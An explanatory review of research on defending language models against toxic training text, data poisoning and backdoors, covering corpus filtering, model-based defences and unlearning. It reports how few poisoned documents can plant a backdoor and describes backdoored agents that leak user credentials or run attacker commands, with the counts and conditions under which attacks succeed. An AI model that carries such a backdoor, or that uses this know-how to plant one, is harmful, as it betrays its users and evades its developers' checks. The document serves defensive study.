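# Corpus cleaning, model-based defences and unlearning compared as protection against toxicity, poisoning and backdoors in language models

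## What are the three threats, and what are the three kinds of defence?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train it in two stages. In pre-training, the first and longer stage, the model acquires most of its knowledge and skill by learning to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly copied from the web. In post-training, developers turn this predictor into an assistant. They give it sample conversations to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), then pairs of answers in which a judge has marked the better one (preference training).

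The two stages use very different text. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes pre-training text as plentiful but low in quality, and the sample conversations as few but good. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. That is too much for people to read, so programs sort it. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Security in Large Language Models*, describe the usual way of producing the corpus: developers collect pages, remove duplicates, filter for quality and cut the remainder into tokens. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out that anyone can add to the raw material by editing a Wikipedia article, writing on Reddit or filling a website.

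### Toxicity, poisoning and backdoors

Toxicity is abusive, hateful or otherwise offensive content in the training text or the model's output. For example, if a user asks how to settle a dispute with a neighbour over a parking space, a model trained on many quarrelsome forum threads might insult the neighbour, even though nobody planned that reply.

The usual definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary whose free scoring service, Perspective API, became the standard tool for measuring it. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to drive people out of the discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, object that the evidence that toxic comments drive people away is mixed, and that Jigsaw's annotators worked to a looser rule, under which rudeness alone was enough. Wang, Zhu and colleagues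 (2024), in *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Model*, use the word more broadly, to cover illegal as well as offensive text, and their examples of the danger include a model that has learned the steps for making a bomb. A filter for insults and a filter for bomb-making instructions detect different things, so a result about one is only indirect evidence about the other.

Data poisoning means deliberately placing text in the training data to change how the model behaves. For example, a kettle manufacturer could fill the web with invented product comparisons so that the next model trained on them recommends its kettles to everyone who asks. This kind of poisoning, which needs no special input to trigger it, is called belief manipulation. Zhang and colleagues tested this with product preferences and with false facts.

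A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model might summarise contracts competently but return gibberish when one contains the phrase "copper heron". OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, a guide from a software-security foundation, warns that testing may well miss a backdoor because the model's behaviour may stay the same until the trigger appears.

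| Threat | Did someone intend the harm? | Does it show on ordinary prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Usually not | Yes |
| Data poisoning without a trigger | Yes | Yes, whenever the subject comes up |
| Backdoor | Yes | No, only with the trigger |

The categories overlap in places. Poisoning is a common way of planting a backdoor, and three of the four attacks that Zhang and colleagues studied had a trigger, so "poisoning" on its own covers both of the lower rows. Researchers also disagree on what a trigger is. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) includes backdoors triggered by a topic, such as a particular politician, as well as by particular words. A model that disparages one politician in every answer about that politician has a backdoor by this definition, but it could equally be classed as a case of belief manipulation. The useful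 test for a defender is whether ordinary users run into the behaviour by accident, because then somebody may notice and complain.

Intent is also hard to identify because it isn't visible in the text. NIST reports a finding by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Anyone searching for planted associations therefore has to assume something about them, such as that they are the strongest in the corpus, and the search is only as reliable as that assumption.

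### Who can cause the harm, and what the defender can see

Toxic text can enter training data without an attacker. Wang and colleagues classify it under "malicious contributors", which seems a poor label for people who wrote unpleasant forum posts years ago without language models in mind. But they are right that some of this text gets in because the corpus is too large for developers to audit. They cite a figure of 0.2% toxic documents for the training data of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

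An outside attacker has a more focused aim but little power. In the threat model (the assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do) used by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker can add documents with any content, up to a fixed share of the corpus, which is 0.1% in most of their experiments. The attacker cannot choose when those documents are used in training, does not know the model's design, and has no control over post-training.

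Das and colleagues assume that the attacker is the model builder, who controls the whole training process, may poison any share of the data up to all of it, and then offers the model on a sharing platform such as Hugging Face. Their builder fine-tunes an existing pre-trained model, so their experiments concern a later stage than pre-training on the web corpus. NIST calls this model poisoning because the victim receives a finished model and never handles the training text. A contractor who fine-tunes a model for a customer has much the same power.

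Das and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly tested backdoor defences against outsiders, who must keep the poisoned share of the fine-tuning data small, typically 5% or less, to escape notice. A defence that works against outsiders may still fail against a builder, who doesn't need to limit the amount of poison to avoid detection.

Defenders also differ in what they can access. An honest developer has both the corpus and the model, and can clean the corpus, inspect the model, or retrain from scratch. Someone who downloads a model can examine every parameter but knows little about the text it was trained on. The downloader in the threat model of Das and colleagues suspects a backdoor, knows nothing about the trigger, and judges the model by its score on a standard benchmark. Corpus cleaning doesn't help this person, because only the developer can clean the corpus, and the developer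 may be the attacker who poisoned it.

### The three families of defence

Corpus cleaning means removing, rewriting or labelling bad text before the model trains on it. Model-based defence means inspecting, pruning or further training a finished model, usually without access to its training data. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or a certain association. The forget set is the set of examples whose influence unlearning should remove.

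One can call all three pre-training defences, because they address harm that enters at pre-training, but only cleaning takes place that early. The other two act on an existing model. Other papers classify defences by when the defender acts or what access the defender needs, so a method such as fine-pruning can get a different label. Fine-pruning deletes neurons (the small computing units of the network) that clean text rarely activates, then trains the model a little more on clean data. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists it among pre-training defences because the defender has access to the training process. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists it among post-training defences, which work on the model's internals using a small clean dataset.

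The pairing of defences with threats comes from a survey by Wang and colleagues, published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in March 2026. They consider who could do damage at each stage of a model's life. For pre-training, they match corpus cleaning to toxic text, and model-based defence to models that a malicious developer has poisoned or backdoored. The defences differ because a developer worried about toxic text has access to the text, while a user worried about a poisoned model has only the model.

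The survey counts more than deletion as cleaning. Some researchers train a second model to paraphrase toxic sentences so that the content survives without the abuse, and others replace discriminatory wording with its antonyms. In every version, the defender has to keep the data useful. The survey groups three quite different methods under model-based defence: ending training before the poison has taken full effect (early stopping), pruning rarely active neurons, and checking inputs for improbable words. For the word check, the defender uses GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to measure how improbable each word is, and treats the most improbable words as likely triggers. Early stopping requires control of the training run, which someone who downloads a model does not have, and the word check screens inputs but leaves the backdoor in place. The survey also says these defences need too many resources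 to apply easily to large models.

A larger problem is that the scheme omits outsiders who plant text in a web corpus. For pre-training, Wang and colleagues treat contributors as a source of toxic and private text, and attribute poisoning to developers. They consider outsiders who poison data only at the fine-tuning stage. But Zhang and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters from scratch on corpora with planted text, and the effects of three of their four attacks lasted through post-training. The defender does have the data in that situation, so cleaning is at least possible, and NIST lists it among the defences against backdoors.

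Unlearning is the third kind of defence, and the survey's pairing leaves it out. Wang and colleagues discuss it in a separate section, mainly as a privacy tool. When someone asks a company to erase their data, as European law allows, the company has to remove the influence of that data from its model. The difficulties they name also apply to removing abusive and planted text. A single document contributes so little to a model that its influence is hard to isolate, removing it can damage unrelated abilities, and there is not enough research on how to check that the removal worked.

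Unlearning closely resembles model-based defence, since both alter a finished model, but unlearning needs a specific target. Pruning and further training on clean text can be done without one. A defender who doesn't know which text was bad, or which association to break, must first use another method to find out. Zhou and colleagues describe one such combination, anti-backdoor learning, in which the defender first separates out the suspicious training examples and then makes the model unlearn them.

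Three threats and three defences give nine combinations to consider. The survey pairs corpus cleaning with toxicity, and model-based defences with poisoning and backdoors, which covers three of the nine.

| | Corpus cleaning | Model-based defence | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Toxicity** | Does a corpus with less abuse produce a less abusive model, and what useful knowledge goes out with the abuse? | Can later training or intervention suppress toxic output, and does it stay suppressed? | Can a model lose abusive language when the examples of it lie scattered across the whole corpus? |
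| **Poisoning without a trigger** | Can a filter tell a planted claim from a sincere one? | With no trigger to find, what would an inspection look for? | Once someone has identified the planted documents, does unlearning them bring back the earlier answers? |
| **Backdoor** | Can a filter find a small number of planted documents in a web-sized corpus? | Can someone who has only the model, and does not know the trigger, find the backdoor or disable it? | Can unlearning break the link between trigger and behaviour, and does it need the original poisoned text? |

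### How researchers measure the answers

Attack success rate is the basic measure for poisoning and backdoors. Zhou and colleagues define it as the percentage of attempted attacks that succeed, so a good defence lowers it. The definition of success varies by attack. For their gibberish backdoor, Zhang and colleagues counted a response as gibberish if another model found it sufficiently improbable. For belief manipulation, they counted a success whenever the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative. An unpoisoned model will do this about half the time if the experimenters picked the planted answer at random, so a 50% rate is no evidence that the attack worked, while for gibberish it would be alarming. The rate therefore needs to be compared with that of an unpoisoned model.

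Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, trigger-free examples that the model gets right. It suits models that sort text into categories. For models that write freely, researchers more often report benchmark accuracy, the score on a standard test of ability. Das and colleagues use MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. Attackers want these scores to be high so that people will adopt the model, and defenders want them to stay high after they repair it. Das and colleagues therefore give the attacker partial credit when a defence removes the backdoor but also removes much of the model's ability.

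Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens) ),

which is the inverse of the typical probability that the model gave to each token. If every token had a probability of 1%, perplexity would be 100, and that is the line above which Zhang and colleagues call a response gibberish. Defenders also use perplexity to screen training text and prompts, since a nonsense word in the middle of a sentence raises it sharply. A fluent lie does not.

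Filters are also measured by their recall, the share of bad documents they catch, and their false-positive rate, the share of good documents they wrongly flag. Because bad documents are rare, a filter with a small false-positive rate can still remove more good documents than bad ones. In a million documents of which 0.2% are toxic, the proportion cited for Llama 2, a hypothetical filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would catch 1,800 of the 2,000 toxic documents and throw out 9,980 harmless ones.

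A toxicity score is the output of a classifier, usually a number between 0 and 1. According to Hartmann and colleagues, a score from Perspective API does not correspond to how severe a comment is or to how many annotators would object to it. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of comments of which half were toxic, a higher proportion than in any real corpus. Researchers then chose a threshold above which text counted as toxic, often without reporting it. In Jigsaw's early evaluations, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. A filter built on such a scorer would delete harmless text by and about particular groups.

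Jigsaw also retrained the model behind the scores over time, without issuing version numbers. When Pozzobon and colleagues ran a later version over RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of sentence openings for testing models, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%, and the order of a published ranking of 37 models changed. A drop in measured toxicity between two papers may therefore be due to a change in the scorer rather than in any model.

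Of the 241 papers in the review by Hartmann and colleagues, 29 used Perspective API to filter training text and 61 used it to evaluate models. When researchers use the same tool for both, the evaluation doesn't reveal what the tool misses. Abuse that it fails to detect stays in the corpus, and it fails to detect that abuse again when the model reproduces it. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. After that, nobody can rescore an old model's output with Perspective, though Hartmann and colleagues have released the scores of 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets.

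## How much poisoned text does it take to change a model?

Researchers used to measure an attacker's power as a share of the training corpus. Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who could write up to 0.1% of it. Developers train larger models on more text, with a common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, so an attacker who needs a fixed share has to plant more documents as models grow. At 1,680 tokens per document, 0.1% is about 7,000 documents for a model with 600 million parameters and about 6.5 million for the 11-trillion-token corpus in NIST's example. On this assumption, the largest models looked safest because hardly anyone could plant that much text unnoticed.

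*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that, for the backdoors it studied, an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents. The number needed barely changed with the size of the model or the corpus.

### The experiment with 72 models

Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and corpus size. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They ran every version with three random seeds (numbers that set the chance elements of training), which made 72 models in all.

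Souly and colleagues planted the same gibberish backdoor that Zhang and colleagues had used. To measure its effect, they had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then visibly degraded. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

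The 250 documents average 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poison made up 0.00016% of its data. The table compares this with the amount the older assumption would have required.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents in a 0.1% share | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
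| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in each run, once the model had seen a similar number of poisoned documents. This was clearest with 500 documents. The threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, and the results can't rule out differences between model sizes within that range.

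### Other behaviours and other stages of training

Because gibberish is a crude behaviour, Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. To avoid the expense of training from scratch, they resumed training from published intermediate versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often regardless of that share.

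The number of poisoned examples in each batch did make some difference. A model adjusts its parameters once after each batch of training examples. When a batch contained many poisoned examples, the attack needed more of them in total, perhaps because the model has to make a certain number of successive adjustments to learn the behaviour. An outsider who plants text on the web can't control how it is batched, and in a real corpus the poison would be thinly spread.

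In a further test, the researchers added batches made up entirely of poison about a quarter of the way through Pythia's training, halfway through, and almost at the end. Four batches were enough each time, however much clean text the model had already been trained on. At 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,000 examples, much more than 250.

Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples they needed changed little when the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They repeated the test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and gave that model the German backdoor as well. That backdoor took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% attack success at all three dataset sizes (1,000, 10,000 and 100,000). Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest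 dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

The Llama test added only ordinary, harmless instructions to the clean data, and the number of refused harmful requests always equalled the number of poisoned examples. The results therefore show that unrelated text does not dilute the poison, but they do not show whether a large surplus of refusals would.

Souly and colleagues also looked for formulas that fit these results. For GPT-3.5-turbo, with n examples in total and β of them poisoned, the best fit was

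attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β).

In this formula, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate, β, grows only with log(log n), where n is the size of the dataset. Increasing the dataset a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, therefore raises β by about five. The formula fitted for Pythia did not include dataset size. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit equally well over the range they tested, so these are weak evidence about much larger corpora.

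The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the training settings. Lowering GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters, raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The number is "near-constant" as the amount of clean data changes, provided the rest of the training setup stays the same.

### What later clean training does

A backdoor fades if training continues on clean text after the last poisoned example. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia models for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate declined gradually. How fast it fell depended on how the poison had been distributed, but with only three cases they drew no general rule. In the Llama experiments, when all the poison came at the start, 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate close to zero.

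Training aimed directly at the behaviour worked much faster. Just 100 German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate in the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and about 2,000 nearly eliminated the backdoor from Pythia. Writing these examples required knowing that the hidden behaviour was answering in German. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted would include such examples only by luck, or if ordinary safety training happened to cover the same behaviour.

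### Why larger models are not safer

Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects offset each other. A larger model trains on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example, so it can pick up the planted behaviour even when poison makes up a smaller share of its data.

There is good evidence that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, used 100 poisoned examples to make models misjudge the sentiment of texts, and a model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many errors as one with 770 million. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, also found larger models more susceptible, though they mention an earlier experiment in which an 11-billion-parameter model resisted one attack better than smaller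 ones. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, poisoned fine-tuning data so that models gave toxic replies to prompts in African American English. The effect was stronger in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model than in a 1-billion-parameter one.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of model sizes. Hu, Hu and colleagues trained three sizes of model from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens with the same 0.1% of poison, so that only the size varied. After all the later training, the backdoor worked on 13% of test prompts in the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% with 1.7 billion and 93% with 4 billion.

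The evidence for the first effect, dilution, is weaker. When Souly and colleagues gave a model of fixed size four times as much clean text, from half the usual amount to double, the attack worked about as well. If clean text dilutes the poison so little, larger models' faster learning has little dilution to offset, so they should need fewer poisoned documents than small ones. The experiments tested only three counts of poisoned documents and could easily have missed such a difference. Dilution may be weak simply because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to make the model unlearn its response to the trigger.

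### A theory of general damage

In September 2026 Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, asked how much worse a model becomes at predicting ordinary text as the poisoned share ε increases. They measured

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of a clean model) − 1,

with both perplexities taken on clean text. They trained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, using gibberish in some runs and switches into French in others. The damage roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·ε^a, in which the exponent a was not a whole number and changed with the model's size and the stage of training.

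A fractional exponent needs explaining because a should equal 2 in a smooth mathematical model of training. In such a model, a small share ε of poison shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The clean model is already at the point of lowest error, where error rises with the square of the distance moved, so the damage should be proportional to ε². Halder and colleagues prove this, then look for a kind of data for which it doesn't hold.

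Their candidate is heavy-tailed data, in which a few rare examples carry very large weight. In their simplified model, the chance that an example's weight exceeds t is t^(−q), so a smaller q means more extreme examples. The learner limits the influence of any single example to a cap, τ. With a low cap it loses what the rare clean examples could teach it, and with a high cap it gives the poison more influence. The best cap balances these two errors, and the damage that remains depends on how much data there is:

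- If the number of examples grows in step with the number of parameters, the two errors add up to roughly τ^(−q) + ε·τ². The best cap leaves damage proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).
- If examples vastly outnumber parameters, the total is roughly (τ^(−(q−1)) + ε·τ)². The best cap leaves damage proportional to ε^(2−2/q).

A poisoned example can do a lot of harm when data are scarce, because it may affect a parameter that few clean examples inform. When data are plentiful, clean examples outweigh the poison on every parameter. For q = 2 the exponents are 1/2 and 1, so reducing the poisoned share a hundredfold reduces the damage tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. Simulations of the simplified model matched both exponents. Applying these results to real language models depends on assumptions that Halder and colleagues say still need to be established.

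The theory neither supports nor contradicts the claim that the number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the training data, determines whether an attack works. Halder and colleagues varied the share, used larger shares than most attack studies, and did not analyse whether the trigger worked. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of harm. A backdoor is meant to leave ordinary behaviour unchanged, and when Souly and colleagues ran a poisoned Pythia model on standard benchmarks, its scores hardly changed. A few hundred documents can therefore install a backdoor while Δ stays close to zero. Share may well be the right measure for predicting general damage, while count is the right one for predicting whether a hidden behaviour takes hold.

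### Harder behaviours and later training

In pre-training, Souly and colleagues tested only simple backdoors that make a model produce gibberish or switch languages, because both effects can be measured before the model has learned to follow instructions. They did not test whether those backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and they left open whether more complicated behaviours need more poison. Two papers from 2026 address these questions.

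In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The backdoor made an agent (a model that carries out actions on a computer) secretly send out the user's credentials. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, but commonly did from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with the share of poisoned examples. Here too, their number determined whether the backdoor worked, but the threshold was about ten times as high as for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. Near the threshold, results depended heavily on chance, and four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

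The share of poisoned data did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also misbehaved without the trigger, which makes them easier to detect.

Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor during pre-training that made an agent run an attacker's command. When 0.1% of the pre-training data was poisoned, roughly half a million documents, the backdoor survived a full, clean post-training process. In the largest model, it worked on 92% of test prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91% after preference training and 93% after reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and earns rewards for completing them. These figures count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts triggered the command. For a single attempt, the final rate was 51%. With a different trigger, a rare string of characters, the backdoor worked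 on only about 10% of prompts even with 32 attempts.

With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was zero in every model that Hu and colleagues tried, and with 2,500 it was at most 1.4%. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, it was 0.6% in the small model, 20.8% in the medium and 0.8% in the large. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the training data explains this pattern. Each figure comes from a single run, and results with 0.1% of the data poisoned had varied widely between seeds, so these runs can't settle whether number or share is the right measure for complicated behaviours in pre-training. They do show that 250 documents are not always enough. Other backdoors have taken only 250, but none of those has been shown to survive post-training, and the one that did survive took far more.

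### What a near-constant count demands of a defence

If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough to change a model, adding clean text to the corpus gives little protection and makes the poisoned documents harder to find. If the documents in the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus were all about as long as the poisoned ones, there would be 155 million of them. Someone who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents. A filter that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the clean documents would remove about 155,000 of them.

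The recall a filter needs depends on how many documents the attacker plants, not on the size of the corpus. If the attacker plants N documents and the model can safely absorb n of them, recall must be at least 1 − n/N. For the gibberish backdoor, 100 documents were harmless, so a filter would have to catch 60% of 250 planted documents, 96% of 2,500, or 99.6% of 25,000. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall.

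Even an imperfect filter makes poisoning harder. One that catches 90% of planted documents forces the attacker to plant ten times as many, unless the attacker can work out which documents will get through. Ordinary curation may also happen to remove some of the poison. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out that needing few poisoned documents helps an attacker only if those documents survive curation.

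Defences that act on the finished model also have to deal with small amounts of poison. They can't rely on a drop in ability to reveal it, because the largest poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pre-training, against 58.3% for the clean one. Unlearning requires knowing what to remove, which may be a few hundred documents among many millions.

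## Does filtering toxic text out of the corpus make a less toxic model?

Filtering makes a model less toxic, and heavier filtering makes it less toxic still. But models trained on heavily filtered text are worse at recognising abuse and at answering ordinary questions, and much of the text that filters remove is harmless. Most of the direct evidence comes from experiments published between 2021 and 2023, on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. More recent work is mainly about alternatives to deletion.

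### How a cleaning pipeline works

A pipeline usually starts with the test that takes the least compute, which is to discard every document containing a word on a blocklist. Several of the experiments below use C4, a cleaned collection of English pages from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Its blocklist was the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

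Heuristic rules then remove pages that aren't usable prose, such as menus, spam and broken text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) lists sentence length, punctuation and repetition among the usual signs. These rules remove abusive text only by accident.

The developer then scores each document with a toxicity classifier and flags those above a chosen threshold. Perspective API's documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose.

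Long pages are harder to score because Perspective accepts only about 4,000 tokens at a time and was trained on online comments. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tested it on web pages by splitting each page into 500-character pieces and taking the highest score, so a single toxic sentence can give a long article a high score. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) found that averaging the scores of the pieces gave inaccurate results, so they decided separately whether to keep or remove each 2,000-token passage.

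Finally, the developer deletes the flagged text, rewrites it or labels it as toxic. The same pipeline might catch some text that an attacker planted, but a toxicity classifier won't detect a politely worded lie.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a corpus has 100,000 documents, of which 4,000 are toxic. Among the 96,000 harmless ones are 1,000 that mention gay people. These figures are invented, but they show how the trade-off typically works.

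| Threshold | Toxic documents caught | Toxic documents missed | Harmless documents lost | Lost from the 1,000 that mention gay people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 480 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,800 | 300 |
| 0.3 | 3,600 | 400 | 19,200 | 600 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 removes another 1,400 toxic documents and another 4,320 harmless ones, or about three harmless documents for each toxic one. Lowering it again to 0.3 removes only 600 more toxic documents and 14,400 more harmless ones, or 24 for each. The toxic documents that remain have classifier scores closest to those of ordinary text, so removing each additional one means losing more harmless documents.

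A threshold that works for one corpus may not suit another. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, kept 85% of C4 with a threshold of 0.2. Longpre and colleagues kept only 61% with a threshold of 0.3, though the higher threshold should have removed less text. This is partly because they started from a version of C4 that had not been filtered with the blocklist, so it still contained the pages with the most obvious bad words.

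### Why harmless text by and about minorities disappears

The filter in the table removes a much larger share of harmless documents that mention gay people than of other harmless documents. Real classifiers have the same fault. Words for minorities are more common in the toxic comments they learn from than in the other comments, so they learn to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) describes the same false association between toxicity and African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak.

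Blocklists do similar damage. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) compared C4 with and without its blocklist, using a model trained on tweets to estimate the dialect of each document. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. In the filtered corpus, 0.07% of documents were in African American English.

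Newer filters reduce harmful content but still make text about vulnerable groups scarcer. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) found this in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, when they surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filtering methods described there.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared four filters on sentences from a 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl that at least one of the filters had flagged. Of these sentences, the list of sexual words used for C4 flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people (people who are not transgender). A list of slurs flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people less often, 3.5% against 5.7%, because it lacks vocabulary associated with them. The sexual-word list also flagged 99% of the sentences that mentioned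 Central Americans, while a classifier built for another corpus, Dolma, flagged 8% of the same sentences.

Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students judge 500 sentences, many of them deliberately chosen because automated systems disagreed about them. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged. This shows that people and filters often disagree about difficult cases, but it doesn't estimate how much harmless text filters remove from a whole corpus, because so many of the sentences were selected for being difficult.

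### What filters find in web-scale corpora

Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft argue that filters make many of these mistakes because they have only two labels, safe and toxic. They add a third, "topical", for pages that discuss a harm without promoting it, such as a news report about a riot or medical advice on self-harm. They apply the three labels to hate and violence, sexual content, illegal activity, self-inflicted harm, and ideological harm such as misinformation, so their "toxic" pages include much that isn't abuse.

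To sort pages, Mendu and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4o, called the Topical and Toxic Prompt (TTP). They tested it on 491 web pages that two experts had labelled. TTP found 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic. Perspective found 51%, and 80% of the pages it flagged were toxic. The comparison is biased towards TTP because the researchers refined the prompt to do well on this collection. The prompt's accuracy depends heavily on the model that runs it. With Gemma 2, an open model from Google, it found only 23% of the toxic pages.

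GPT-4o is too expensive to run on trillions of tokens, so HarmFormer, a classifier with 149 million parameters, was trained on its labels. HarmFormer caught 81% of the pages that TTP had labelled toxic, and 88% of its flags agreed with TTP. For hate and violence, the category closest to the usual meaning of toxicity, it caught only 44%, and 59% of its flags agreed. Most of its false alarms were pages that reported a hateful or violent act without endorsing it. These scores measure agreement with TTP, not with people. The test set also had a smaller proportion of safe pages than the web does, so a larger proportion of flags would be wrong in a real corpus.

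Mendu and colleagues then ran TTP on a million pages from each of three sources. FineWeb, like C4, is a cleaned corpus drawn from Common Crawl.

| Source | All toxic pages | Toxic: sexual | Toxic: hate and violence | Topical: hate and violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

Both cleaned corpora contain much less toxic sexual content than Common Crawl, but slightly more toxic hate and violence. Keyword filters probably explain some of the reduction in sexual content, since pornography tends to use predictable words, while hatred is easier to express in ordinary ones. In FineWeb, pages that discuss hate and violence outnumber pages that promote them by about twelve to one, so a filter that can't tell the two apart would do far more harm than good.

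Mendu and colleagues also built a test called HAVOC from 10,376 web page passages, each cut at the point where a model was most likely to continue with something toxic. They gave these openings to six base models (pre-trained but not post-trained). The models produced toxic text in 27% of cases overall, 76% when the opening was already toxic and 12% when it was safe or topical. Base models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given. Mendu and colleagues did not train a model on filtered text, so their results don't show how much these rates would fall with better filters.

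### How much less toxic the models become

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 for toxicity on Perspective. The strictest filter left only 22% of the documents. They gave each model the openings in RealToxicityPrompts, sampled 25 short continuations per opening, and counted how often at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5.

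| Training text | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered C4 | 44% | 87% |
| Threshold 0.2 | 28% | 63% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 20% | 56% |
| Threshold 0.05 | 17% | 41% |

Human raters agreed that filtering reduced toxicity. They also found that most of the continuations Perspective still scored as very toxic after strong measures were false alarms. With the strictest filter, 30% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". The scores are therefore probably too high, though they also leave out any abuse that Perspective can't detect.

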